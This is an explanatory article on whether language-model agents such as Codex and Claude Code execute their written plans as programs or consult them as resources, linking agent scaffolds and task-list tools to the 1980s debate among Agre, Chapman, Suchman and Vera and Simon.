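# Plans in language-model agents: programs to execute or resources to revise

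## How a language-model agent makes and uses a plan

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result. For example, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can take a description of a software bug, then search the code, run commands and edit files until they have a result to return.

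Language-model agents commonly write plans in plain text. A plan may be a sentence or two in the model's reasoning, a checklist on the user's screen, or a long document in a file. Agents also depart from their plans, so it is unclear how a plan affects what they do. It might be a program that the agent executes, in which case the plan fixes the next action. Or it might be a resource that the agent consults and interprets along with everything else it sees. The difference matters to anyone who reads a plan to predict or supervise an agent. Telling how an agent uses its plan requires experiments on how models behave, as well as inspecting the software to see how engineers built the plan into it.

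### The parts of an agent

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs, given a user's description of the fault and a copy of the code. The agents' instructions split this job into four phases. The agent first navigates the code to find where the fault probably lies. It then reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails as long as the bug is there. Next it patches the code, and last it validates the patch by running that test again along with some new ones.

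A language-model agent is built around a language model, a system that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything that should affect its output has to be in its prompt, the text it receives, and the length of the prompt is limited. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of how its coding agent works, defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, including both the tokens it reads and those it writes.

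A model can act on files and other software only by writing a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool (run a command, edit a file) and supplies the details. The code around the model, called the scaffold or, by many engineers, the "harness", then carries out the request. ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works*, which uses the term "harness", says that the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness runs commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

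In Codex, the scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions and the user's message and sends it to the model. The reply may contain reasoning, tool calls or both. The scaffold runs any tool calls and collects their output. According to the trade magazine InfoQ (2026), it then adds the tool calls and the reasoning to the original prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model for another round. The scaffold ends the loop when the model returns a closing message for the user.

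OpenAI explains that when the user replies, the next prompt contains the whole conversation, including earlier tool calls. Prompts therefore keep growing, and a single turn with hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window. To free up space, scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary.

A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the model's reasoning, its actions and their results in order. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer or action, and in which it may reason or plan. InfoQ describes the reasoning in Codex's output as typically consisting of steps in a plan, so the chain of thought is the obvious place to look for a plan. The standing instructions can also contain a plan that a human wrote, and a task list or file can contain one that the agent wrote earlier.

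Wherever its text is stored, a plan can affect what happens next only if it is in the prompt when the model makes its next choice, or if the scaffold's code reads it and acts on it. If the model writes a plan at step 3 and compaction drops it at step 40, the plan can no longer affect the model's choice at step 41 through the prompt.

### Thought, action and observation

The basic loop of present-day agents comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. Researchers had until then mostly studied these two abilities separately. A model that only reasons cannot check its reasoning against the world and can build a long argument on an invented fact, while a model that only acts tends to lose track of where it is in the task.

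The paper puts the idea formally, and the formal version is worth having because it settles what a plan is in this kind of agent. At time *t* the agent has just received an observation oₜ from its environment and has to choose an action aₜ from a set A of things it can do there. It chooses on the basis of its context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

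Yao and colleagues then enlarge the set of actions to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. When the agent picks something from L, it produces a thought. A thought leaves the environment unchanged, so no observation comes back. Its whole effect is to lengthen the context by one item:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A plan is one of several kinds of thought. Yao and colleagues also list extracting the important part of an observation, supplying common sense, tracking progress, and handling exceptions. In their example, a cook finds that there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce and pepper instead. In the formalism, a plan such as "first find the file, then write a test" enters the context in the same way as the remark about the salt. The definitions don't require the next action to follow the plan. The next action depends on the whole context, including the plan, and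 how much the plan influences that action depends on the particular model.

In 2022, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, one to six worked trajectories in the prompt and did not change its weights. Human annotators had written the thoughts in these trajectories by typing what they were thinking next to what they did. For question answering, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer, and every action came with a thought. In a text game set in a simulated household, where a task can take an expert more than 50 steps, the model produced thoughts only occasionally and determined when to do so. In the trajectories for that game, the annotators used thoughts to break the goal into subgoals, note when a subgoal was complete, pick the next one, and guess where in a house an object was likely to be.

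*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAct as in effect an "always-plan" strategy, since it prompts the model to reason before each action. That description fits the question-answering version of ReAct better than the household version, where the model could go many steps without writing a thought, and a thought isn't necessarily a plan.

The loop has no built-in way to detect that a plan has stalled. Yao and colleagues report that the model frequently got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. In their question-answering experiments, the model chose each step, but code limited the run to seven or five steps, depending on the dataset. In one variant, a run that reached the limit without an answer switched to a method that used reasoning alone.

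Because the plan is text in the context, a person can also change it. Yao and colleagues mention as an advantage that someone watching a run can correct the agent's course by editing one of its thoughts.

Current coding agents generally no longer need the worked examples, because developers train models to reason before they answer or act. The cycle is the same. Liu and colleagues give a recorded run of SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, with DeepSeek-R1 as the model:

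| Steps | What the agent does | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the faulty file, `nanops.py` | Navigate |
| 2–3 | Writes a test that triggers the bug and runs it | Reproduce |
| 4 | Edits the file | Patch |
| 5–7 | Writes and runs a more thorough test | Validate |
| 8 | Edits the file again to cover corner cases | Patch |
| 9 | Runs the test again, then submits the patch | Validate |

Each row stands for at least one turn of the loop. At step 8 the context holds the bug report, the first edit, the new test and its output. The model might write a thought such as "the fix misses an edge case, so it needs another condition", and then write the tool call for the edit. SWE-agent's standing instructions listed the four phases in order, but a plan of this sort is only "advisory", as Liu and colleagues put it, because the scaffold has no code to enforce it. The agent could therefore return to patching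 at step 8 without changing the plan. In another run under the same instructions, the agent spent its first four steps reproducing the bug before it had looked through the code. In a third, it navigated for three steps, made an edit and submitted the result without writing any test.

### Four ways to build a plan into the loop

An engineer who wants the plan to constrain the agent more can move some decisions out of the model and into the scaffold. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, distinguish four structures and build a separate piece of code, an executor, for each.

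**A fixed plan.** The model writes a complete plan before the first action, and the executor follows it without revising it. Suppose such an executor had handled the bug in `nanops.py`, with the four phases as its plan. The code would hand the model the first item, navigate, and the model would open files until it had found the fault. The code would then move on to the second item. The model would still have a good deal to choose, because "reproduce the bug" describes a job and does not name a command. Somebody has to turn it into a test file with particular lines in it, and that is the model. What the model would not choose is the order. Up to step 7 this imaginary run could match the recorded one action for action. Then the more thorough test exposes the corner cases, and the list has nothing left on it. The second edit has no place in the plan, so the run ends with the first patch and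 a test that fails. (An executor could permit edits during validation, of course. The plan would then be looser than it looked.)

An agent can combine **a planner, an executor and a replanner**, a structure Oota and colleagues call sequential. The agent carries out the current step, checks the outcome, and revises the rest of the plan when necessary. After step 7, a replanner could add "patch the corner cases" and "run the tests again", and the run would end as the recorded one did. The code makes the agent review the remaining plan after each step, while the model determines what the remaining steps contain and, to that extent, what the agent does next.

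**An orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator breaks the task into subgoals, delegates each to a specialised worker, and collects the results. For the bug, one worker might locate the fault and another write the test. The model writes the tree of subgoals, and code then executes it. In a run that Oota and colleagues print, the executor dispatched 13 units in the tree's order. A worker chooses its actions within its own subgoal but does not choose which subgoal comes next.

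In **a search over several plans**, the model writes several candidate plans, the code runs each one separately, and a judge scores the finished runs against a rubric and picks the most promising. The judge chooses only after every step has been taken, unlike a chess program, which looks ahead before it moves. The agent must therefore be able to attempt the task several times without harm. It can do this with a bug fix, since each attempt can have its own copy of the code, but not with sending an email. Search also uses more computing than the other three structures because most of the runs are discarded.

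In the full system of Oota and colleagues, the model first chooses one of the four structures for the task. A fixed lookup, with no model involved, then sends the task to the matching executor, and the chosen structure determines the control flow from there.

For comparison, they also ran Plan+ReAct, in which the model again chooses a structure and writes a plan to suit it, but the plan then goes into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop. The plan's text can be identical in both arrangements, but in the first the executor's code dispatches the steps, while in Plan+ReAct the model reads them along with the rest of its prompt and chooses its next action in the usual way. A reader therefore can't tell from the plan alone which arrangement produced it, or how strictly the agent must follow it.

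Paglieri and colleagues let the model control something that the four executors leave to code, namely the moment at which a new plan gets written. Each reply from their agent contains an action. If the model judges that a new plan is worth having, it puts one in front of the action, between two markers, and the scaffold stores that text as the current plan. If it does not, the old plan stays in force. They write this as

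pₜ = dₜ · ψ(cₜ, pₜ₋₁) + (1 − dₜ) · pₜ₋₁

where dₜ is 1 when the model chooses to plan and 0 when it does not, and ψ stands for the writing of a new plan from the context and the previous plan. (The sum is shorthand. Nobody adds texts together; the formula selects one or the other.) The action then depends on both the context and the current plan. Although the notation separates a policy for deciding, one for planning and one for acting, a single model plays all three parts in a single string of output. Paglieri and colleagues compare this with agents that must plan every *k* steps, for various fixed values of *k*, and with agents that never plan. How well any of these schemes works on a given kind of task is a matter for measurement. What the design shows is that "does the agent replan?" contains two questions, who writes the new plan and who says when.

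### Task lists in coding agents

The source code and developers' documentation for coding agents suggest that a plan constrains an agent's work much less than a program would. Users mostly see the plan as a checklist whose steps are ticked off as the work goes on, which makes it look like a program being executed.

OpenAI's engineers introduced Codex's `update_plan` tool in the code change *Initial planning tool (#1753)*. They instructed the model to call the tool at the start of a task with a short list of one-sentence steps, each marked pending, in progress or completed, and to call it again whenever it finished a step. They also told the model to send revised steps with an explanation if the plan needed to change, so they expected revision from the beginning. Nearly all the rest of the change concerns the display, which has a progress bar, a tick for a finished step and an arrow for the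 current one.

In AGCodex, a third-party offshoot of Codex, the function that handles the model's call is in *plan_tool.rs*. It checks that the list has the right format, sends it to the user interface, and returns "Plan updated" to the model. It doesn't compare the new list with the old one or help choose the next action. It also doesn't check whether steps marked "completed" ever took place, so a model that marked every step completed before doing any work would get the same reply. The tool's description, which the model sees, allows at most one step in progress at a time, but the function doesn't check that either.

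In a comment above the function, its programmer wrote that it "doesn't do anything useful" beyond giving the model a structured way to record a plan that other software can display. The programmer added that being forced to come up with a plan and write it down might help the model, but left open how this affects performance. AGCodex's instructions to the model describe benefits for the user. They state that using the tool "helps demonstrate that you've understood the task" and that plans can make complex work clearer and more collaborative.

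The list can still affect the agent, because the tool call that contains it becomes part of the prompt, like any other tool call. The model therefore has its own checklist as input in later rounds. The list works like a ReAct thought written as a tool call.

The `update_plan` tool may do more in later versions of Codex. OpenAI made it available to everyone by default on 21 October 2025, according to *Agent IDE* (2025), a public mirror of the source. The company turned it off by default on 31 August 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's personal blog post *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026). Vaughan writes that by then the tool did help the agent keep track of its progress. The prompts for compaction and for continuing a long task referred to the plan, so the model still had a short summary of finished and unfinished steps after the scaffold had cut down the history. Without such a record,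 he writes, an agent starts to repeat work it has already done.

Vaughan says the change was made because many teams had connected Codex to an outside task tracker such as Jira or Linear, so the model had two places to record progress and would use one, the other, or both. He also advises switching the tool off for unattended runs because nobody is there to read the checklist. This advice is hard to reconcile with his first point. If the list stops an agent from repeating itself after compaction, a long unattended run would seem to need it as much as any other. He distinguishes the checklist from `update_goal`, a different tool that tracks whether the agent's overall objective is active, paused or complete. An agent can pursue that objective without a list of steps.

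Claude Code has also moved away from written to-do lists. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described the list as a way to manage tasks and show users progress. The first tool for this, `TodoWrite`, rewrote the whole list at every call. Its successors create and change items one at a time. According to Anthropic's guide to the change, an item can also have an owner and name other items that block it. The model can retrieve the current list, which puts the plan back in the prompt after the original text has gone. But Anthropic now supplies these tools by default only with Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. It says newer models track multi-step work without a written list, and it advises developers to turn the tools on only if their own application reads the calls, for a log or a progress display. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this description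 of its own models. If it is right, the visible checklist was at most an aid that newer models don't need.

Other developers use the same kind of list. LangChain's *WRITE TODOS TOOL DESCRIPTION*, the text that this widely used agent library gives the model, warns that the tool tracks the work and does not deliver the answer. It also advises against calling the tool when the task is clear and takes only a few steps. The Agent Client Protocol, a common format in which agents report their plans to other software, requires the agent to send the complete list with every update. It also includes a message for withdrawing a plan that the user has rejected or the agent has abandoned.

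A plan can also serve as an agreement with a person before work begins. GitHub (2026) offers a plan mode in Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the command line. In this mode, the model asks clarifying questions, writes an implementation plan, and waits for the user to review it before writing any code. GitHub says this helps users catch misunderstandings early, make informed decisions about the approach, and stay in control of complex tasks. These benefits would remain even if the agent later departed freely from the approved plan, although a user who has just approved a plan presumably expects the agent to follow it.

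For very long jobs, some developers keep the plan in a file. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* includes a document of instructions for such plans and reports that a very similar one enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. Because the file is outside the context window, compaction cannot remove it, and the agent can reopen it when needed. The agent also learns when to write such a plan by reading a second file, `AGENTS.md`, which calls it an "ExecPlan". OpenAI says that the name is arbitrary and that it did not train Codex on it, so any effect the name has comes from the model reading and interpreting the definition in its prompt.

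## A plan as a program and a plan as a resource

AI researchers were arguing about whether plans fix actions long before language-model agents existed. In the 1980s the agents were robots and players of simple video games, and a plan was a list of symbols that a planning program worked out in advance. Agre and Chapman (1988) named the two sides in *What are plans for?*, contrasting a "plan-as-program" view, on which using a plan means executing it, with a "plan-as-communication" view, on which using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. The second view treats a plan as a resource, one of several things an agent can draw on in deciding what to do.

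### The plan as a program

The program view came into artificial intelligence from psychology. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram defined a plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order in which it performs a sequence of operations. For an organism, they wrote, a plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticized this view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which quotes these definitions at length.

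The definition is causal, in that a creature executes a plan only when the plan actually controls the sequence of its operations. Behaviour that happens to match a plan does not count. Miller and colleagues also use "plan" for a rough sketch of a course of action, which does not fit the comparison with computer programs, since computers do not run rough sketches.

The Stanford Research Institute applied this view to a physical robot in Shakey, a project it began in the mid-1960s. Shakey had to find its way through a series of rooms, avoid obstacles, and move objects from one room to another. Its planning program, STRIPS, started from the goal, looked for an action that would achieve it, made that action's preconditions the new subgoals, and worked backwards until it reached the robot's current state. For example, to get a box into the next room, Shakey must push it there. It must be beside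 the box to push it, and it must drive across the floor to get there. The plan is this chain in reverse order, so Shakey drives to the box and then pushes it into the next room. A second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution.

Agre and Chapman describe the general form of such systems. The planner builds a plan from primitive actions with blanks to fill in, such as PUT-ON(x, y), and from operators that set, for example, the order of those actions. The executive, which carries out the plan, performs each primitive action and checks only the conditions that the planner specified. It has no information about blocks or rooms beyond what the plan contains. It may not reorder steps, substitute others or fill gaps, and if it runs into trouble it returns control to the planner.

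In the notation of the ReAct loop, where aₜ is the agent's action at time *t*, the program view amounts to

aₜ = E(p, kₜ, mₜ)

Here p is the plan, kₜ is the program counter (the number of the step the executive has reached), and mₜ is the result of any checks the plan prescribes at that step. E is the executive, which is the same for every task. The formula leaves out anything else the agent could notice at time *t*.

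Agre and Chapman had four doubts about this view. First, finding a plan that an executive can run blindly is a very hard computational problem, and Chapman had published proofs in 1987 of how hard some versions of it are. Second, the world also changes independently of what the agent does. In their example, someone who needs a pen is heading for the kitchen door. If the door turns out to be shut, that is a contingency, and a careful planner might have covered it with a branch. If another pen happens to be lying on a nearby desk, that is an opportunity, and a planner would have to foresee a huge range of these for the executive to look out for them. Third, a dumb executive needs every detail spelled out, which no planner can do for a realistic task. Fourth, a plan to put A on B is useful only to something that can tell which object is A. This is easy if every object has a bar code, but it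 takes work with luggage in airports or turnings on a road, and any knowledge of the setting may help.

Some systems of the time could already replan. In "interleaved" planning, the executive returned control to the planner when something went wrong, and the planner made a new plan. Agre and Chapman compared this to waiting for your car to hit something before you change direction. An agent that reconsiders only after a failure also misses opportunities, such as the pen on the desk. The sequential structure that Oota and colleagues built for language models partly addresses this objection, because the agent checks the outcome of every step even when nothing has failed.

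### The plan as a resource

The route from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away is hard to describe without a map. Three people who didn't know the area found the station with one sentence of directions: turn left outside the door, go to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill, take the first right and look to the left.

The sentence leaves out most of what a walker needs to know. No sign near the crossing marks Essex Street, which bothered the walkers, but they all went on correctly. "The hill" identifies one street because only one hill is visible from that corner. To reach it, the walker has to make a short detour around a fence, and then recognize that neither a driveway nor a car park is "the first right". A sensible walker will also ignore the instruction to go down the street if it is full of slush. An executive of the kind described above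 would have stopped at the fence. The directions worked because the people using them could look around and knew how streets work.

On the communication view, an agent is continually redeciding what to do, and the plan is one thing it consults. Using the plan means working out how it bears on the situation at hand, and Agre and Chapman put no limit on how much reasoning this may take. For them, a plan is good enough to act on if somebody with ordinary sense can find some way of doing what it describes. As a formula, this is

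aₜ = π(cₜ), where cₜ includes p

π stands for the agent's whole way of choosing an action from its context. The formula describes a ReAct agent's software almost literally, except for the randomness in how the model picks its words.

Agre and Chapman extend the idea to plans that an agent makes for itself, proposing that using your own plan is much like following somebody else's instructions. A language-model agent is in roughly that position when, at step 40, it reads in its prompt a checklist that it wrote at step 3. They offered the proposal as a hypothesis, though, and their evidence was mostly about people instructing other people. Besides the three walkers, they had videotapes of pairs playing arcade games. When one player called "Turn left!", the other would first kill a monster on the right or pick up something valuable, then turn left, and neither thought that anyone had disobeyed.

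The two ways of using a plan can produce the same behaviour. Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position the penguin has to walk to a cube, kick it so that it stops against a second cube, walk round to the top of it, and kick it at the bee. A planner could write down those four steps, and the executive that runs the plan would make the last kick because its program counter had reached four. Pengi, which has no plan, makes the same kick because its visual system finds a bee in line with the cube. The two would behave differently if the bee moved after the third step. Pengi would not kick, but the executive would, unless the plan included a check of the bee's position.

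### Suchman's argument, step by step

Suchman opens by contrasting two navigators, an example that goes back to the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course beforehand and spends the voyage keeping to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with an island he wants to reach and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water along the side of the boat. He can point towards the island at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that everyone, however much they plan beforehand, ultimately acts like the Trukese navigator, responding to conditions as they arise.

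Her case for this runs roughly as follows.

1. A plan describes an action in general terms, and leaves out an indefinite number of the circumstances in which somebody will carry it out.
2. More detail does not close the gap, because every addition rests on further assumptions that nobody has stated.
3. Whoever uses the plan must therefore work out on the spot what it means there.
4. The plan cannot direct this work, because this work is what applying the plan consists in.
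5. So the plan does not determine the action.

Suchman supports the claim about detail with an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students. They had to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. The task grew each time Garfinkel asked for more precision, and the students eventually gave up. Suchman argues that every sentence they wrote in the right-hand column created something more to explain, so they were not copying out a fixed list. For the claim about working things out on the spot, she compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can omit most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, but the traveller cannot tell from the map alone which bend in the road they have reached.

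The conclusion follows from the premises if "determine" means "fix completely", but that is a weaker claim than some Suchman makes. She also writes that plans are a product of our reasoning about action and not the mechanism that generates action, which sounds as if a plan might make no difference at all. The premises don't support that stronger claim, because a traveller can still choose one road over another because of a map that leaves out nearly everything.

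The 1987 book, which grew out of the 1985 report, has an example with the same ambiguity. A canoeist about to run a set of rapids plans a route down the river. Once in the current, Suchman writes, "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on whatever skills you have. On the same page, she says the plan's purpose is to put the canoeist in a good position to use those skills. So the plan affects where the canoe enters the water, but after that it provides little guidance on the next stroke.

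Suchman left the original text almost unchanged in the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), published twenty years after the first, but she restated the problem more narrowly. She writes that prescriptive representations presuppose "contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify". In an added chapter, *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices*, she recommends treating plans as artefacts and studying how people make, use and fight over them. In both formulations plans are still incomplete, and neither suggests that a plan stops mattering once the action starts.

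Suchman's evidence about machines came from a large Xerox photocopier that customers complained was too complicated. Her colleagues built a computer-based help system for it on the planning model, treating what a user did as steps in a plan. The system could register only actions that changed the state of the machine, so it missed most of what the user was looking at, trying or misunderstanding. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman said the system could not follow people's actions "just by assuming that they were carrying out a plan". An earlier system, NOAH, guided apprentices through repairs and treated a "yes" as confirmation that the user had understood the instruction and carried it out. AGCodex relies on the same assumption about a model when its function accepts any step marked "completed".

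### Commitments, and accounts after the fact

Neither view captures what people mean when they say that they *have* a plan. Someone can know a good plan for robbing a bank without planning to rob one. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that having a plan involves a commitment to act on it. Suppose I decide on Monday to take the train to Leeds on Friday. I then turn down a lunch in London that day, because the plan rules it out. I still have to choose a train, because the plan is partial. If somebody mentions on Tuesday that Leeds is rainy, I don't reconsider the trip. Bratman thought that creatures with little time to deliberate need commitments like this to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

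A commitment of this kind needs as much interpretation as the directions to the subway. Bratman disagrees with Agre and Chapman about how much weight it carries. They give a plan the same status as the agent's other resources, which include a string tied around a finger. For Bratman, a plan differs from the string because it resists reconsideration and so prevents some redeciding. (There are rules and experiments on when an agent should reconsider.) A plan can therefore be both vague and binding. Nothing in the ReAct loop makes a plan binding. If a checklist in the prompt binds a language model at all, it does so because of training or the wording of the instructions.

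"Plan" can also mean an account that someone gives after acting. Suchman adopts the philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that we describe our actions as purposeful either beforehand or afterwards. She adds that people often discover what they wanted only when they come across it, and then describe their earlier steps as having led there all along. Researchers can check this claim on language-model agents because the logs contain both the agent's actions and its report of them.

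People read plans into other people's behaviour just as readily. Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found sensible advice in the answers. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. Suchman also cites experiments by Schmidt and colleagues in which people watched a series of actions and tried to identify the plan behind them. They tended to settle on a single guess and, where possible, explain away actions that did not fit before giving it up. Readers who find a neat plan in an agent's trajectory may likewise have supplied the neatness themselves.

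### Vera and Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, and Alonso Vera thought the whole movement had misunderstood what it was rejecting. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) used "symbol" to mean a pattern that a system can store, compare with other patterns, and use to get at whatever the pattern stands for. A system of such symbols can plan ahead, but it doesn't have to; it can also respond moment by moment to what is in front of it.

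Vera and Simon give the example of a driver on a bend, who acts on something like the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". Detecting the curve takes elaborate visual processing, and the response sets off an equally elaborate sequence of muscle movements, but the driver is aware of neither. Suchman and others had described smooth, skilled action as happening without rules or representations. Vera and Simon reply that this confuses being unaware of a symbol with not having one. They also argue that the systems people held up as examples of situated action were thoroughly symbolic.

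They also criticized Suchman's canoe example. Experienced canoeists would find her claim bizarre, they write, and stunt performers often say that 99 per cent of the work is in the planning. They argue that anyone likely to have to abandon the route halfway down the rapids would be foolish to set off. On their account, most plans are strategies rather than fixed sequences. A strategy determines each successive action from current information about the situation, so a good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering from a deviation.

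This answers any critic who thinks a program has to be a rigid list. But a strategy in Vera and Simon's sense still determines the action, with the situation as one of its inputs, so they are defending a better version of the program view. Very little of such a strategy is in the route that the canoeist traced from the bank, and most of it is years of practice. Vera and Simon count that practice as part of the plan, while Suchman counts it as what the canoeist falls back on when the plan runs out, so to that extent they disagree only about what to call a plan. They disagree in substance about whether recognising the current that the plan referred to is symbol processing. Even if it is, we would still have to find out how far the route traced from the bank controls the paddling.

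Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* with the five-page *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. The introduction to *Plans and Situated Actions* in the anthology *The New Media Reader* cites this reply for her considered position that plans exist and AI researchers don't have to give them up, but should think of them as products of situated action and resources for it, not as what controls it. Vera and Simon had read her as denying any causal relation between plans and actions. But a plan must sometimes affect what people do to be useful as a resource, so her position implies a causal relation and leaves open how strong it is. She can also accept nearly everything Vera and Simon say about symbols.

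William Clancey, of the Institute for Research on Learning, made a different point in that issue. In a reply also titled *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) called it a category error to assume that the structures in a brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols that people make. The warning is useful for language models whether or not it is right about brains, because it is easy to confuse a plan in English with the numerical machinery that processes it.

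### Whether activity needs plans at all

Chapman defended a stronger claim, that much orderly activity involves no plan at all. He was arguing against Matthew Ginsberg, who had attacked universal plans. A universal plan is a table that gives an action for every situation the agent could be in, where a situation is one combination of sensor readings. Ginsberg objected that the table is too big to store. With *n* sensors that each read yes or no, there are 2ⁿ situations, which for 30 sensors is more than a billion rows. If the agent has A possible actions, there are A^(2ⁿ) different tables, and writing down a typical one takes about 2ⁿ · log₂ A bits. Ginsberg thought that Pengi was a universal plan with some of the rows wrong, and that the objection applied to it too.

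Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument holds for a table filled in arbitrarily, but that real tasks have structure a small mechanism can exploit. The counting argument would also make vision impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Pengi also keeps a little information in its visual system about what it has just been looking at, so unlike a table it can respond differently to the same readings.

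Chapman then built a program, Blockhead, to prove the point. Ginsberg had suggested that no system of this type could stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", because the number of arrangements grows so fast. Blockhead copies any stack of blocks it is shown. With 45 blocks there are 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 logic gates. It uses three markers to keep track of blocks. The first is on the block in the model stack that it is currently copying. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter and puts the second marker on it, runs the third up to the top of whatever is piled on that block, and moves the pile to the table one block at a time. Then it adds the block to the new stack, moves the first marker up by one, and starts again. The copy is finished when the first marker reaches empty space. Blockhead never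 has a list of what it will do next, or any description of the blocks it is not using.

Chapman acknowledged that Blockhead was a trivial program, written in a day, and that its visual system looked up the positions of the blocks instead of seeing them. One can also object that the model stack is always in view and Blockhead consults it block by block, so the stack does much of what a written plan would do, and that Chapman built the routine into the circuit. Still, Blockhead shows that an agent can complete a long, orderly task without any stored description of its future actions, so order in a trajectory is poor evidence that the agent was following a plan.

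Chapman still wrote that making and using plans is necessary for many tasks. He expected such plans to be much simpler than the activity they describe, because a sensible user needs guidance only where the next move isn't obvious. LangChain similarly advises models to skip the to-do list when a task is clear and short.

### Four hard cases

The wording of a recipe does not determine whether it is used as a program or as a resource, though some wordings suit a machine better than others. A cook can follow "Fry the onions until golden, then season to taste" by looking and tasting, but the instruction is useless to a simple executive that can do neither. A bread machine can execute a recipe given as a series of times and temperatures, and it will bake for the set time even if somebody forgot the yeast. A cook can treat the same settings as a rough guide and take the loaf out early.

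**A program with a branch for failure.** An executor for bug fixes might have the rule "if the new tests fail, go back to patching". It could have produced the same nine steps as the run that Liu and colleagues recorded, in which the agent returned to patching at step 8. All of this executor's flexibility was written into the plan before the run began. If the bug report turns out to describe the wrong bug, the branch for failing tests doesn't apply, and the executor can respond no better than one with no branches.

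PLANEX, the program that executed plans for the robot Shakey, did not always take the steps in order. As Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson explained in 1972, it stored with each step the conditions that had to hold for the rest of the plan to work from there. It continued from the latest step whose conditions held, so the robot could skip steps that luck had made unnecessary and repeat a step that had failed. But PLANEX checked those conditions against its own model of the rooms. Suchman reports that it assumed each move had succeeded, within a margin of error, and used the camera only when the accumulated error had grown large enough. It could not reinterpret a step to suit new circumstances. Shakey therefore fits the view of a plan as a program, and it shows that this view requires a fixed rule for getting from the plan to the next action but not a fixed order of steps.

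Everything a language model does is the output of a program. Ordinary software computes each token from weights that stay fixed throughout a run. When an agent writes a plan and acts on it, the plan is part of the data that this program takes in, like a shopping list typed into a word processor. The agent therefore need not be executing the plan itself as a program.

So Vera and Simon could be right that every intelligent agent is computational, and Agre and Chapman could still be right about how such an agent uses a plan. The two views differ on how a plan relates to the actions that follow it. The same agent can use one plan as a program and the next as a resource, and a single plan can combine both uses. In the fixed-plan executor of Oota and colleagues, code takes the steps in order, as a program would, but within each step the model interprets a phrase such as "reproduce the bug" much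 as the walkers interpreted "the hill". People also vary in how they use plans, and a pilot reading an emergency checklist aloud may come closer to using a plan as a program than a language model ever does.

### Four tests

Because the relation is between a plan and actions, an observer can look for it without a theory of what happens inside the agent.

**Are the steps done in order?** This is the easiest test to run, because it needs only the plan and the trajectory. Extra steps, missing steps and changes of order are evidence against the program view, unless the plan or its executor allows for them, as Shakey's did. Perfect order is much weaker evidence for the program view, because a plan that lists the obvious steps in the obvious order will match what the agent would have done without it.

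**Does editing the plan change the action?** An experimenter changes one step of the plan, leaves the rest of the context alone, and lets the agent continue. If the plan is a program, the agent follows the edit exactly, even when the edit is silly. If the plan is a resource, a sensible edit may change the action, while a silly one may have no effect or the agent may remark on it. If no edit ever changes the action, the plan is neither a program nor a resource, and is at most a commentary on actions that have some other cause. Of the four tests, this one bears most directly on whether the plan causes the action.

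**What happens when the world does not match the plan?** Suppose the plan's second item is "open `nanops.py`" and somebody has renamed the file. An executive fails to open it, then stops, calls the planner or takes whatever branch the plan provides. An agent that uses the plan as a resource looks for the file under another name, as the walkers did with the unmarked street. This test distinguishes the two only if no branch of the plan covers the mismatch. Opportunities test this better than obstacles, because planners seldom write branches for them. An experimenter could leave a correct patch in a neighbouring folder and see whether the agent uses it to fix the bug.

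**Does code or the model choose the next step?** Anyone with access to the scaffold can answer this by reading it before the agent runs. If code chooses, the plan is a program at the level of its steps, even if the model has freedom within each step. If the model chooses, the scaffold allows it to depart from the plan. Only the other tests can show whether it does, because the source code would be the same whether the model followed its checklist as rigidly as PLANEX or ignored it after the first line.

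## Finding a valid plan in classical planning problems

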